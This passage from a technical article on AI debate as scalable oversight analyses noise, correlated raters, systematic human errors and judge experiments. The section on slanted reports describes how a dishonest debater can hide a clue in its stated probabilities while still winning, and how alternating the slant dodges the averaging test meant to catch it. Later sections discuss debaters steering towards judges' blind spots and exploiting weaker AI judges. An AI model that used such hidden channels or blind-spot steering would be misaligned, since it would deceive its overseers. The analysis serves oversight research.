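For a single question, the judge could ask one person and be right at least two times out of three, which is better than the protocol's guarantee. With these constants, the debate needs fewer human answers than $M$ only when $M$ makes more than about 20 million times $K^2$ queries. Reducing the chance of a wrong verdict from 40 per cent to 1 per cent would also require repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority result.

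The constants are also demanding for an honest debater. If A says 75 per cent and the true share is 74 per cent, B can challenge the figure and will almost certainly win. Yet when $K$ is 1, an error of one percentage point in every answer changes the final probability by less than that much.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not optimise these constants. They say the Lean version uses different ones and advise readers to "trust the formalized constants" if unsure. The paper doesn't list the Lean constants, so anyone who needs the exact figures has to find them in the Lean files.

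Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, shows that 3.3 million samples give the same guarantee as 20 million. The proof has a total margin for error of $\frac{1}{15}$, the difference between $\frac{1}{3}$ and $\frac{2}{5}$, but allots only a tenth of it to A's small exaggerations. Allotting half lets $d$ fall to 30 and reduces the number of samples needed to about 150,000, which is still impractical for a question that requires a lawyer.

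The theorem therefore establishes how the number of human judgements grows, not that people could run this protocol as written. A computation can become a thousand times longer without requiring more human judgements, provided that $K$ stays the same, and random disagreement between judges does not by itself give the dishonest side an advantage. Earlier theory of debate did not model random judgements. Irving called the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step". In their 2026 paper on debate query complexity, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that previous work had not analysed how much human effort oversight takes in practice.

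### Writing instructions that tolerate noise

$K$ depends on the instructions as well as the people who answer, so whoever writes the instructions can reduce it. Suppose lawyers accept every sound clause with probability at least 0.9 and every unsound one with probability at most 0.1. Asking one lawyer about each of 2,000 clauses is useless, because even a perfect contract has practically no chance of receiving 2,000 yeses. $M$ can instead ask 101 lawyers about each clause and go by the majority.

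The proof uses the Lipschitz condition only to show that moving every probability by less than $\frac{1}{d}$ changes the result by at most $\frac{1}{150}$. We can check this directly for the contract, where $d = 6$. If support for a sound clause falls by $\frac{1}{6}$, from 90 to about 73 per cent, a majority of 101 lawyers rejects it about three times in ten million. The chance that this happens to any of 2,000 sound clauses is about 0.06 per cent, well below the limit of $\frac{1}{150}$. An unsound clause is equally unlikely to pass.

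With $d = 6$, the published formula gives about 32,000 samples for one dispute, and Hoeffding's inequality reduces this to about 5,300. The full review takes 202,000 opinions, so the debate now saves work. The saving is far greater if $M$ checks all 1.33 billion combinations of three clauses, because a full review with 201 lawyers per combination would take 268 billion opinions, while a dispute would still take at most 32,000. A also needs much less precision, since the judge accepts any figure within about four percentage points of the observed share.

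Majority votes correct only random errors, so they don't help with a trap that most lawyers overlook. They also work badly when lawyers are almost evenly divided over a clause. One such clause is enough to raise $K$ to about 8 with a panel of 101. In the version with a witness, A writes the contract, and a dishonest A may fill it with clauses that divide lawyers. The theorem covers such contracts only if its value of $K$ holds for every contract A could propose. The instructions could instead require a clear majority, such as 70 of the 101 lawyers, but A could then write clauses that about 70 per cent of lawyers would accept.

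## Independence, and errors that do not average out

The protocol for noisy judges settles a dispute by asking many people the same question, so that their errors cancel. Suppose the judge asks a thousand lawyers about clause 7, but they all work at one firm and have just heard a partner's talk on the dangers of vague drafting. Their answers may reveal less about lawyers in general than twenty answers from twenty firms. The theorem assumes that every answer is an independent draw, which rules this case out. Its proof relies on independence in several places, and each of these assumptions can fail while the others hold.

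### Where the proof uses independence

When B disputes a probability, the judge needs many independent answers to one question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the Chernoff bound, which limits how often the average of many independent yes-or-no answers is far from the true share. The debaters rely on the same bound when they estimate each probability by sampling their own predictions of human answers. The debaters need $192d^2\ln(100T)$ samples per step, which is about 80 million for $d = 150$ and a million steps.

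The judge's sample size contains $\ln 100$ instead of $\ln(100T)$, because the judge checks a single step and B has to choose it before the judge asks anybody. A trainer might store people's answers and reuse them to save money. If B has access to the stored answers, it can look for a step where the sample happens to be unrepresentative. With a million stored samples, of which one in a thousand is too far off, B has about a thousand ways to beat an honest opponent.

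Answers to different questions must also be independent. A states each probability given only the bits that the step reads, which usually leaves out how people answered earlier questions. Suppose half of all lawyers accept every clause they see and the other half reject every clause. A lawyer who reads a whole contract of 20 clauses accepts all of them with probability $\frac{1}{2}$. In the debate, A states $\frac{1}{2}$ for each clause and 20 separate draws decide the answers, so the contract passes about one time in a million. The debate correctly reproduces a review in which a different lawyer reads each clause. If the client wants to know how one lawyer would judge the whole contract, $M$ has to ask about the whole contract in a single question.

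Cross-examination requires copies of a debater that do not communicate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a developer can run several copies of a language model or, with fewer resources, query one model after deleting the earlier messages from its input. Deleting the messages stops one copy from passing information to another, but it doesn't make the copies behave differently. This helps in the map-colouring debate, because an honest debater's copies must all answer from the same colouring. But a copy that has to produce random numbers must give unpredictable answers.

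The stochastic protocol draws each bit using the sum of the debaters' two numbers, which is safe only if the honest side's number is uniformly random and independent of everything else in the debate. Suppose B's copy always replies 0.37 when asked for a random number. If 60 per cent of lawyers would accept a clause, A can contribute 0.73. The fractional part of the sum, 1.10, is then 0.10, which is below 0.60, so A writes a yes. A can do this for every doubtful clause without misstating a probability, so B has nothing to dispute.

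Even rounding can make the error too large. Suppose B's copy chooses evenly among 0.00, 0.01 and so on up to 0.99, and A always contributes 0. The result is at most 0.60 in 61 of the 100 cases, so A writes a yes 61 per cent of the time instead of 60. For $d = 150$ the proof requires errors below $\frac{1}{150}$, or about 0.67 percentage points, and this error is a full point. A trainer can avoid the whole problem with an outside source of random numbers, as Irving's Lean code does.

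### Asking the same question twice

Holland and colleagues state in their summary of the formal model that a repeated question gets a fresh answer. A trainer who needs a second answer could look up the first one, ask the same person again, or ask somebody else, but only asking somebody else matches the stochastic oracle. Suppose $M$ asks twice whether clause 7 is sound and outputs 1 if the answers differ. If half of all lawyers would accept the clause, two separate lawyers disagree half the time. Looking up the first answer never produces a disagreement, and a lawyer who remembers the first answer will probably repeat it.

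If a trainer has a small pool of 50 lawyers, and each always answers a given question the same way, then 20 million answers to that question give no more information than one answer from each lawyer. The trainer could instead define the correct probability as the share of these 50 lawyers who say yes. Fifty answers, one from each lawyer, would then settle a dispute exactly, but the verdict would reflect the opinion of the pool rather than the profession.

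Repeated questions also cause the gap in the printed proof. The proof works backwards, so when a question repeats, it overwrites the probability A stated later with the one A stated first. The Lean code appears to avoid this by including the full record of earlier bits in every question.

The Lean approach also seems to allow for judges with a memory, because a question's probability can depend on earlier answers if the question includes everything that came before. With the lenient and strict lawyers, A would then state $\frac{1}{2}$ for the first clause and, after a yes, 1 for each of the others. But to settle a dispute about the last clause, the judge would have to find people who have read the same record and given the same answers so far. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean theorem counts only queries, so it leaves out this extra reading. The paper's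 bound on the judge's time includes it, and the judge saves no reading when every query contains the whole record.

### Correlated raters

Suppose $N$ raters answer one question, each says yes with probability $p$, and the correlation between any two of their answers is $c$. If $c$ is 0, the answers are uncorrelated, as they would be if the raters were independent. If $c$ is 1, all the raters give the same answer. A single answer has variance $p(1-p)$, and two different answers have covariance $c\,p(1-p)$. The sum of all the answers contains $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances, so the variance of their mean is

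$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\bigl(1+(N-1)c\bigr)}{N}.$$

The panel is therefore worth as much as $N/(1+(N-1)c)$ independent raters. As $N$ grows, this number approaches $1/c$, so with $c = 0.05$ no panel is ever worth more than 20 independent raters. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the panel's share and the true one, stops shrinking too. For $p = \frac{1}{2}$:

| Raters asked | Worth in independent raters, if $c = 0.05$ | Standard error, if $c = 0.05$ | Standard error, if independent |
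|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 0.190 | 0.158 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 0.122 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 0.113 | 0.016 |
| 20 million | 20.0 | 0.112 | 0.0001 |

The judge's tolerance for $d = 150$ is $\frac{1}{600}$, or about 0.0017. The standard error never falls below 0.11, 67 times the tolerance. Assuming that the panel's errors follow a normal distribution, $c$ would have to be below about 0.0000005 for an honest A to win the 98 per cent of disputes that the proof requires.

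A modest difference in how panels are briefed can produce a correlation of 0.05. Suppose lawyers as a whole are evenly divided over a clause, but half of all panels receive a briefing that stresses legal risk and half receive one that stresses the cost of delay. If the first briefing lowers support to 39 per cent and the second raises it to 61, the correlation within a panel is about 0.05. A large panel will then report about 39 or about 61 per cent, and never 50. An honest A who correctly states 50 per cent loses every dispute, so a dishonest B can defeat a true claim by objecting to the first such figure.

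Correlation is less of a threat to soundness. When the claim is false and B objects to a wrong figure, the panel's share will rarely fall within $\frac{1}{600}$ of that figure by chance. But if A can find out which briefing the panel received, A can state 61 per cent for an evenly divided clause, and the judge will confirm it.

A wider tolerance doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The contract review with 101 lawyers per clause needs only $d = 6$, which widens the tolerance to about 4.2 percentage points. But with $p = 0.9$ and $c = 0.05$, the standard error stays above 6.7 points.

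The majority votes in $M$ may remain reliable under the same correlation, depending on what causes it. Suppose each member supports a sound clause with a probability of 97 per cent in half of all panels and 83 per cent in the other half. Then $c$ is about 0.05, and a majority vote of 101 members practically never rejects the clause. Now suppose the probability is 90 per cent in 99.4 per cent of panels, while the other 0.6 per cent receive a misprinted definition and reject the clause unanimously. Again $c$ is about 0.05. But if each of 2,000 sound clauses has its own panel, about 12 clauses will be rejected, and $M$ will almost certainly reject a perfect contract.

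### How to tell whether raters are correlated

Raters can agree often without being correlated. Two raters agree on a question with probability $1-2p(1-p)(1-c)$, where $p$ is the probability that each says yes and $c is the correlation between their answers. If 95 per cent of lawyers accept a clause, two independent lawyers will agree about it roughly 90 per cent of the time. If lawyers are evenly divided, a correlation of 0.05 raises agreement only from 50 to 52.5 per cent. That increase is easy to miss, but a correlation of 0.05 limits even the largest panel to the value of 20 independent raters.

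A better test puts the same question to several panels and compares their shares of yes answers. With ten panels of 100 lawyers and an evenly divided question, the standard deviation between panels is about 5 percentage points if the answers are independent and about 12 if $c = 0.05$. These thousand answers would almost certainly be enough to detect that difference, but not a correlation of 0.001, which raises the standard deviation only to 5.2 points. Even that correlation keeps the standard error above 0.0158, more than nine times the tolerance for $d = 150$, however many lawyers are asked.

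The test also cannot find a mistake that all the panels share. If every lawyer in the country has learned the same wrong rule, a random sample of lawyers still gives independent answers, but $p$ reflects the mistake, so the judge gets a precise estimate of a mistaken opinion. If only one firm teaches the rule and the judge recruits everyone from that firm, the answers are correlated, and recruiting more widely helps.

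### Whether more people or new wordings help

Adding people helps more when they come from different groups. Suppose answers have a correlation of 0.05 within a firm and none between firms. A thousand lawyers from one firm are then equivalent to 19.6 independent raters, ten lawyers from each of 100 firms to 690, and one lawyer from each of 1,000 firms to 1,000. But lawyers from different firms can still give correlated answers if they all see the same misleading summary of the contract.

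A trainer might therefore vary the wording. In the formal model, a query is an exact text, so a reworded question is a different query and may have a different probability. Wording effects do not contradict the theorem, but they give influence to whoever words the question. The trainer has this influence if the instructions fix the wording, and A has it if the question quotes A's transcript.

Suppose the share of yes answers varies between reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If a thousand people see one wording, the judge learns the share for that wording, not the average over all wordings. To estimate the average precisely enough for $d = 150$, the judge would need about 19,000 independently chosen wordings. For $d = 6$, about 31 would be enough, but 31 wordings from one language model may all bias the answers in the same direction. In the contract example,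 the judge can vary only the accompanying instructions, because a reworded clause is no longer the clause in the contract. Asking one lawyer several wordings is also not equivalent to asking several lawyers, since a lawyer who recognises the question may repeat the earlier answer.

### Copies of one model share their mistakes

The debaters need to predict accurately what people will answer, and if A and B are copies of one language model, their predictions are wrong in the same places. Suppose 60 per cent of lawyers would accept a clause, but the model predicts 80 per cent. B can sample the model's prediction 80 million times, but this only gives a very precise estimate of the model's 80 per cent. When a dishonest A states 80 per cent, B has no reason to object, and neither would ten more copies of B.

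A separately trained opponent might have noticed the error, and A would find it harder to guess that opponent's mistakes. The proof doesn't cover shared errors, because it assumes both debaters can sample the true oracle. With $d = 150$, an honest B's estimates should be within $\frac{1}{1200}$ of the truth, less than a tenth of a percentage point, when A's figure is accurate.

Pieces of evidence can also share errors. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a later protocol in which honest debaters can only count on winning if the argument is stable. The post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* explains that one way to make an argument stable is to take a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence for each sub-claim. The protocol's designers concede that this independence "cannot be verified via calls to the oracles". For example,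 ten news reports may each convince a human judge even though all ten repeat one press release, and asking about each report separately won't reveal the shared source. The post's author describes it as a formal treatment of a problem the designers had already listed as open, and says that no specialist has checked it.

### Slanted reports that still win

A debater can also introduce small errors on purpose, all in the same direction. Holland and colleagues study a debater who wins by arguing for a true claim and uses the argument to convey something else. In their example, the debater argues that a bridge is unsafe and also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The debater can prove the bridge unsafe with accurate evidence while choosing evidence that points towards neglect.

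They use a search problem to show that a correct answer can carry extra information. A list has two halves, and the task is to find any one of its marked entries. In one case, three quarters of the marked entries are in the first half, and in the other, three quarters are in the second. A program that checks random entries until it finds a marked one is always right, and takes equally long on average in both cases. But the entry it returns comes from the second half with probability $\frac{1}{4}$ in the first case and $\frac{3}{4}$ in the other, so it is a clue to which case holds. A program that can choose where to look first could produce such a clue deliberately.

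In the stochastic protocol, A can hide a clue in the probabilities. Let $Q$ be a hidden fact that is either $+1$ or $-1$. At each step A estimates the probability honestly, then adds a small amount $\Delta$ if $Q = 1$ and subtracts it if $Q = -1$. Holland and colleagues prove that if $\Delta$ is below $\frac{1}{16d}$, A wins almost as often as an honest debater would. The reason is that B has too little to object to:

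- A's honest estimate is almost always within $\frac{1}{16d}$ of the truth.
- The slant adds less than $\frac{1}{16d}$.
- B's estimate is almost always within $\frac{1}{8d}$ of the truth.

The two debaters' figures therefore differ by less than $\frac{1}{4d}$, while B objects only if they differ by at least $\frac{1}{2d}$. If $M$ outputs 1 with probability $\frac{2}{3}$, the slanting debater still wins at least 65.4 per cent of the time.

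With $d = 150$, the slant must stay below $\frac{1}{2400}$, or about 0.04 percentage points. A single bit then reveals almost nothing about $Q$, but the slant adds up over many bits because its direction never changes. Suppose every true probability is $\frac{1}{2}$. After $T$ steps, a record with $Q = 1$ contains on average $2\Delta T$ more ones than a record with $Q = -1$, while chance alone moves the count by about $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{T}$. The ratio is $4\Delta\sqrt{T}$, so how well the record reveals $Q$ depends on $\Delta^2T$.

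$\Delta^2T$ reaches 1 after $2400^2$ steps, or about 5.8 million. The two kinds of record then differ by 4,800 ones on average, and the number of ones in each kind has a standard deviation of 1,200. A reader who knows the true probabilities can work out $Q$ correctly about 98 per cent of the time.

By the theorem, the record reveals at least a constant multiple of $h\cdot\min\{1,\Delta^2T\}$ bits, where $h$ measures the initial uncertainty about $Q$. Holland and colleagues' proof gives $\Delta^2T$, but they write $\Delta T$ when discussing the result. With $\Delta T$, the leak would be large after only 2,400 steps. If $Q$ is initially equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, the theorem guarantees only about 0.19 bits after 5.8 million steps, whereas the example above reveals at least 0.84.

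In most debates, only a small share of the steps can carry the clue. The theorem assumes that every true probability lies between 0.01 and 0.99, because A cannot slant a step whose result everyone can compute. A contract review may take a million steps, but most just copy text. If the only uncertain steps are 2,000 human answers, a slant of $\frac{1}{2400}$ in each raises a reader's chance of guessing $Q$ from 50 to only about 51.5 per cent.

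A wider tolerance makes the protocol less demanding to run, but it also lets A leak hidden information much faster. With $d = 6$, A can slant each probability by almost $\frac{1}{96}$, and $\Delta^2T$ reaches 1 after about 9,200 uncertain steps.

With a slant below $\frac{1}{16d}$, A is almost always safe even if B objects, because the judge will find A's figure close enough to the truth. A larger slant works only if B follows the prescribed strategy. For $d = 150$, B would then tolerate a slant of about $\frac{1}{350}$, which cuts the 5.8 million steps to about 120,000. But the judge would reject a figure that far off, so if B is trained to win, it should learn to object.

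The reader also has to know the true probabilities very precisely to get the clue from the bits. A human judge doesn't know them that precisely, but another AI system that predicts raters as well as A does might. Holland and colleagues measure how much information the judge receives, whether or not the judge notices it.

An objection can reveal $Q$ at once, because the judge then sees the probability that A stated. Suppose A averages ten samples, so that an honest estimate is a multiple of 0.1, and uses a slant of 0.03. The judge can then infer that $Q = 1$ from a figure such as 0.63, or that $Q = -1$ from 0.57. Rounding the stated probabilities to one decimal place would remove this particular clue.

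### Testing many reports together

To catch a persistent slant, Holland and colleagues let B make a second type of objection, that A's last $W$ figures were too high or too low on average. The judge then samples all $W$ questions and rules against A if the average discrepancy is at least $\frac{1}{4d\sqrt{W}}$. Honest errors partly cancel over many steps but a constant slant doesn't, so the average can expose a slant too small to see in any single figure.

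They prove that an honest A still wins a true claim with probability at least $\frac{3}{5}$. If A slants every figure by $\frac{1}{d\sqrt{W}}$ or more, the probability falls to at most $\frac{1}{150}$. This threshold for the slant falls to $\frac{1}{16d}$, the largest slant that is safe without the test, only when $W$ reaches 256, whatever the value of $d$.

The judge needs $192d^2\ln(100W)$ answers for each of the $W$ questions. With $W = 256$ and $d = 150$, this comes to about 11 billion answers, roughly 560 times as many as an ordinary dispute requires. With $d = 6$, the total is still 18 million. The debaters' sampling does not increase.

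A can respond by keeping its slant just under the new limit, which slows the leak but does not stop it. $\Delta^2T$ then reaches 1 after about $d^2W$ steps. Quadrupling $W$ quadruples the number of steps A needs, but more than quadruples the number of human answers. If $W$ covers the whole debate, $\Delta^2T$ stays below $\frac{1}{d^2}$ and the leak is negligible, but the judge would then ask people far more questions than a direct run of $M$ requires.

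A can also avoid the test by alternating the slant. If $Q = 1$, A adds $\Delta$ at odd steps and subtracts it at even steps, and if $Q = -1$, A does the reverse. The average discrepancy is then close to zero, but a reader who knows the pattern learns as much as before. Holland and colleagues claim only that the test limits the strategy they study, not that it keeps the record free of hidden information.

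The test depends on independent raters even more than an ordinary dispute does. With $d = 150$ and $W = 256$, the judge looks for an average discrepancy of $\frac{1}{9600}$. If the same briefing raises support by 11 percentage points on all 256 questions, the raters' bias is about a thousand times that threshold, so A loses even if it is honest.

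## Systematic errors in unknown places

Suppose clause 212 of a contract contains a trap that only one lawyer in five notices. A single lawyer gives the right answer 20 per cent of the time, a majority vote of 11 lawyers about 1 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of 101 practically never. More opinions therefore make the verdict worse, even if the lawyers are independent. Only a different question could help, such as one that shows the clause next to the definition it changes.

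This would not count as an error in the doubly-efficient theorems, because the oracle's answers define what is correct. To study such errors, we need a model in which the correct answer doesn't depend on what people say. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes one.

### An oracle that is sometimes wrong

Irving describes the human oracle as a function $H: X \to \Delta Y$, where $X$ is the set of questions, $Y$ is the set of answers, and $\Delta Y$ is the set of probability distributions over answers. Using distributions allows for disagreement between people. $M(H)$ is the full procedure, which needs too many human judgements to run.

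Debate normally assumes that $M(H)$ would give a safe answer. This requires $M$ to query $H$ often enough to overcome random noise, and to find other questions to ask where people are systematically wrong. Irving considers this a lot to demand, so he starts from a less careful procedure $N$, which would be safe if $H$ made no errors or perhaps only random ones. One example is a review that puts each clause to 101 lawyers and follows the majority. It handles random noise but fails at clause 212, where the majority is wrong.

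To repair $N$, he assumes that people do not make too many errors. Let $\mu$ be a probability distribution over questions and $\varepsilon$ a number between 0 and 1. His assumption, called $G$, is

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\left[H \text{ is wrong on } x\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

For a yes-or-no question, we can count human judgement as wrong when most people would answer incorrectly. $G$ limits the number of errors without specifying where they are. Irving leaves errors in known places to other methods. For example, if trainers know that lawyers misread double negatives, they can keep double negatives out of the questions.

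### Letting the attacker overrule the judge

As before, A defends a claim and B attacks it. Irving adds a rule that lets B overrule some of the human answers. B chooses a classifier $R$, which marks each possible question with a 1 or a 0, subject to two conditions:

- If the debate reaches a question $x$ with $R(x) = 1$, B may replace the oracle's answer with any other.
- $R$ may mark at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions, weighted by $\mu$.

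This power is useful even though the debater who holds it may be dishonest. Suppose A's claim is false and A would win only because people get certain questions wrong. By assumption $G$, those questions make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total, so B can mark exactly those and supply the right answers. The debate then proceeds as if $H$ never erred, and $N$ is safe with such an oracle, so A loses. This requires B, but not the trainer, to know where the errors are.

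The rule protects soundness but gives up some completeness, because A may be unable to win when defending a true claim. B may mark any set of questions within the limit and replace correct answers with false ones. If some permitted set of changes would defeat every argument A could make, B will choose it. Otherwise, A has a winning argument whichever set B chooses. With unlimited computing power on both sides, A can therefore win exactly when there is an argument that is robust to an $\varepsilon$-fraction of errors.

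### Ten thousand rewrites and fifty judgements

Suppose $\mu$ gives equal weight to a million questions and $\varepsilon$ is 1 per cent. B may then rewrite 10,000 answers, while a debate about one contract may depend on only 50. If the contract is sound only when all 50 answers are yes, B can make A lose with a single rewrite, even when the contract is perfect. To prevent this, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below one in a million, and $G$ would then mean that lawyers get none of the million questions wrong.

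Having several arguments for the same claim helps A very little. B chooses $R$ before the debate, so A can look for an argument with no essential question in $R$. But B needs to mark only one essential question in each argument to prevent this. A would need more than 10,000 arguments, no two of which share a question. At 50 questions each, these would use over half of the million questions.

Claims about a large share of the questions can survive B's rewrites. If the claim is that most of the million answers are yes, and the true figure is 60 per cent, B can lower it only to 59 per cent. A claim about clause 212 could also survive if it rested on a majority vote over 20,001 relevant questions, all of which people answer correctly. If people already get 10,000 of the relevant questions wrong, A needs 40,001, because the argument has to withstand their errors as well as B's rewrites. The procedure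 can be this long because the judge in a debate checks only the disputed step, but it is hard to find 40,001 different questions that all bear on one clause.

Wei Dai raised the same problem in a comment on Irving's post, using a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program eventually stops. No actual program can do this in every case. Suppose A and B debate whether a program $T$ stops, and $\mu$ gives equal weight to all programs. The oracle answers relevant to $T$ concern a tiny fraction of all programs, so B can change them all. A can then win only by settling the question without the oracle.

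Wei Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy is. Human judgement has far more structure than the behaviour of arbitrary programs, so A might be able to reach the same conclusion by asking about something else. But the objection requires only that the relevant questions are few compared with B's allowance, and the contract example shows this can easily be true of human judgement. Irving replied to another part of the comment but not to this objection.

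The objection also assumes that B chooses $R$ after hearing which claim is under debate. Wei Dai asked whether this was the order, and Irving's more detailed protocol follows it. If B had to choose earlier, and the 50 questions were randomly selected from the million, B's rewrites would miss all 50 about 60 per cent of the time. B could still mark every human error, since these errors don't depend on the claim. But a B trained to win as many debates as possible might instead mark questions that many sound contracts rely on, and leave rare human errors uncorrected.

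### A frozen copy of the attacker

For questions of 100 bits, $R$ would need $2^{100}$ entries, so B cannot write it down. Irving solves this with cross-examination, using a frozen copy of B as the classifier. He calls the debaters Alice and Bob, and the copy Cliff.

1. The trainer poses the question for debate.
2. The trainer saves a snapshot of B. This is Cliff.
3. The trainer draws sample questions from $\mu$ and asks Cliff which ones to reject, to check that the share is no higher than $\varepsilon$.
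4. A and B debate. When they reach a question for the human judge, the trainer asks Cliff whether to reject it, and if Cliff says yes, B sets the answer.

Cliff returns to the saved state after every question, so its choices cannot depend on what it heard before. A and B both continue from the same point, so they can predict what Cliff will reject. The sampling in step 3 requires no human judgement. In 10,000 draws, a Cliff that rejects 1 per cent of questions will reject about 100, and one that rejects 2 per cent will reject about 200. However, Cliff must not be able to tell the test from the debate, or it could accept everything in the test and reject everything in the debate.

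Cliff also has to choose which questions to reject before anyone has made the argument. Irving suggests building Cliff gradually as the debate moves from the main claim to narrower ones, but he does not know how to do this. Different branches can lead to the same question, so the rejections cannot simply be divided among the branches.

If B has limited computing power, it can mark only sets of questions that it can describe efficiently. If people's errors follow no pattern that B can compute, some will remain uncorrected. Irving suspects that something meaningful still holds in this case, but he is not confident.

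### Which questions the error rate covers

The judge's error rate depends on the distribution of questions $\mu$, and Irving considers two candidates. The natural distribution covers the questions people normally receive. The induced distribution covers the questions that reach the judge once the debaters have learned to play well. These can differ greatly. If lawyers get 10,000 of a million ordinary questions wrong, a skilled debater A may steer an ordinary debate so that all 50 of its questions come from those 10,000. The lawyers are then wrong about 1 per cent of natural questions but 100 per cent of the questions in the debate.

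With the rewriting rule and a natural $\mu$, an honest B can correct all 50 answers. But a question that quotes a newly drafted clause would almost never come up naturally. B can therefore mark every question about the new contract with practically no penalty, and A can never defend it.

Suppose instead that $\mu$ is the induced distribution, and that the debaters use only 50 questions, equally often. Each question then has weight 2 per cent, so B can't mark any of them when $\varepsilon$ is 1 per cent. But $G$ now implies that lawyers answer all 50 correctly, which assumes away the problem. If the distribution covers a thousand debates with 50 separate questions each, B may mark 500 questions and can use them all against one contract. Neither choice of $\mu$ makes an error rate of 1 per cent useful for checking a particular contract.

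Trainers can observe the induced distribution by watching the trained debaters, but they may not know the natural one. $G$ remains an assumption in both cases. The induced distribution also changes as training continues, so an error rate measured earlier may no longer apply.

There are good reasons to expect this change to be for the worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure concentrates AI agents' mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. Voudouris makes a similar argument about debate in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, where he says debaters can steer towards a judge's blind spots. He proposes juries of human judges as a partial remedy, but warns that a jury can amplify a bias its members share.

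Experiments with AI judges give some reason for both hope and concern. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wells and colleagues (2026) found that training debaters against a weaker AI judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. It also reports that Kenton and colleagues found that models exploited the reward less after debate training than after ordinary training with AI feedback.

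### Whether anyone can measure the error rate

Wei Dai's other objection was that experiments cannot determine $\varepsilon$, because many of the questions people would have to answer have no independent source of correct answers. One of Irving's two responses was to put more effort into some of the answers, for example by giving a team of experts more time, and see how often the ordinary judges differ from those answers. This gives some information about $\varepsilon$ if we know $\mu$, which he concedes is hard.

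The sample sizes are manageable when $\varepsilon$ is large. If experts check 300 random questions and find no errors, we can be 95 per cent confident that ordinary judges make errors the experts would catch on fewer than 1 per cent of questions. Showing that this rate is below one in a million would take about three million checks. This method also misses any error that the experts share.

Irving's other response is to set $\varepsilon$ according to what the system can tolerate. A trainer would raise it until the debates stop producing useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving says this option "isn't amazing". The method finds the largest error rate the system can guard against while remaining useful, but people's actual error rate may be higher.

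Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, called for a much richer theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and manipulation pushes their mistakes in a predictable direction. In Irving's model the judge's answer depends only on the question, so the question has to include the judge's tiredness or any earlier attempt at persuasion.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses a different error model, in which a person checks one AI system's answer over several rounds. Anyone applying the model must supply two limits for each round, one on how often a check passes a false claim and one on how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. The model does not require choosing $\mu$, but the first limit is useful only if it holds for the false claims that people find most convincing.

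### What misleads human judges

Recent experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer that is wrong about half the time. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. In the debate condition, each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

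Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied claims about COVID-19. From a pool of 650, they selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. They collected 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources.

| Experiment | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
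|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped in both studies, although many judges were still wrong afterwards. The evidence from Carro and colleagues is weaker than it looks in the table, because their debate group started 10 points lower. With about 100 people in each condition, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance.

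The results by type of session show how much a judge's errors depend on what the machine argues. In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions, the judge was right at first and the consultant argued for the wrong answer. The judge was still right at the end in only 49 per cent of these sessions. In debates, judges abandoned 12 to 20 per cent of their initially correct answers, depending on their initial confidence, compared with 27 to 41 per cent in consultancy overall.

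Confidence is only a partial guide to who is right. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgements that people made with at least 85 per cent confidence after a debate, accuracy rose from 61 to 75 per cent, but just over a quarter of the judgements remained. Combining judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 46 to 65 per cent, while letting the judges talk to each other after the debate added nothing.

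A judge who has time to research an answer can still be misled. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4 and knew that such answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received guidance from GPT-4 on what to look up.

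Accuracy was 73 per cent with the guidance and 74 per cent without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time, so participants would have done as well by accepting every answer without research. Their confidence in GPT-4's answers rose after the research even when those answers were wrong. When they found no contrary evidence, many took that as support for the answer. Domain experts judged that only 39 per cent of the lines of research suggested for the wrong answers would have helped a non-expert.

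If people accept an answer whenever they find nothing against it, they will tend to be wrong about the same questions as the AI system they are checking. This is awkward for the error model. Irving's protocol treats $H$ and its errors as fixed before the debate. A question that quotes A's argument is formally like any other, but the share of such questions that people get wrong depends on how persuasive A is.

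None of these experiments measures $\varepsilon$. The participants decided whole disputes, whereas a judge in the theoretical protocols might check one narrow step. The researchers deliberately chose questions that non-experts find hard. They also assigned the statements that the debaters argued for, so Carro and colleagues describe their results as evidence about average cases, not about the claims that an adversary would search for.

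Earlier experiments had mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy in their reading experiments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that many of the judges' errors in those consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

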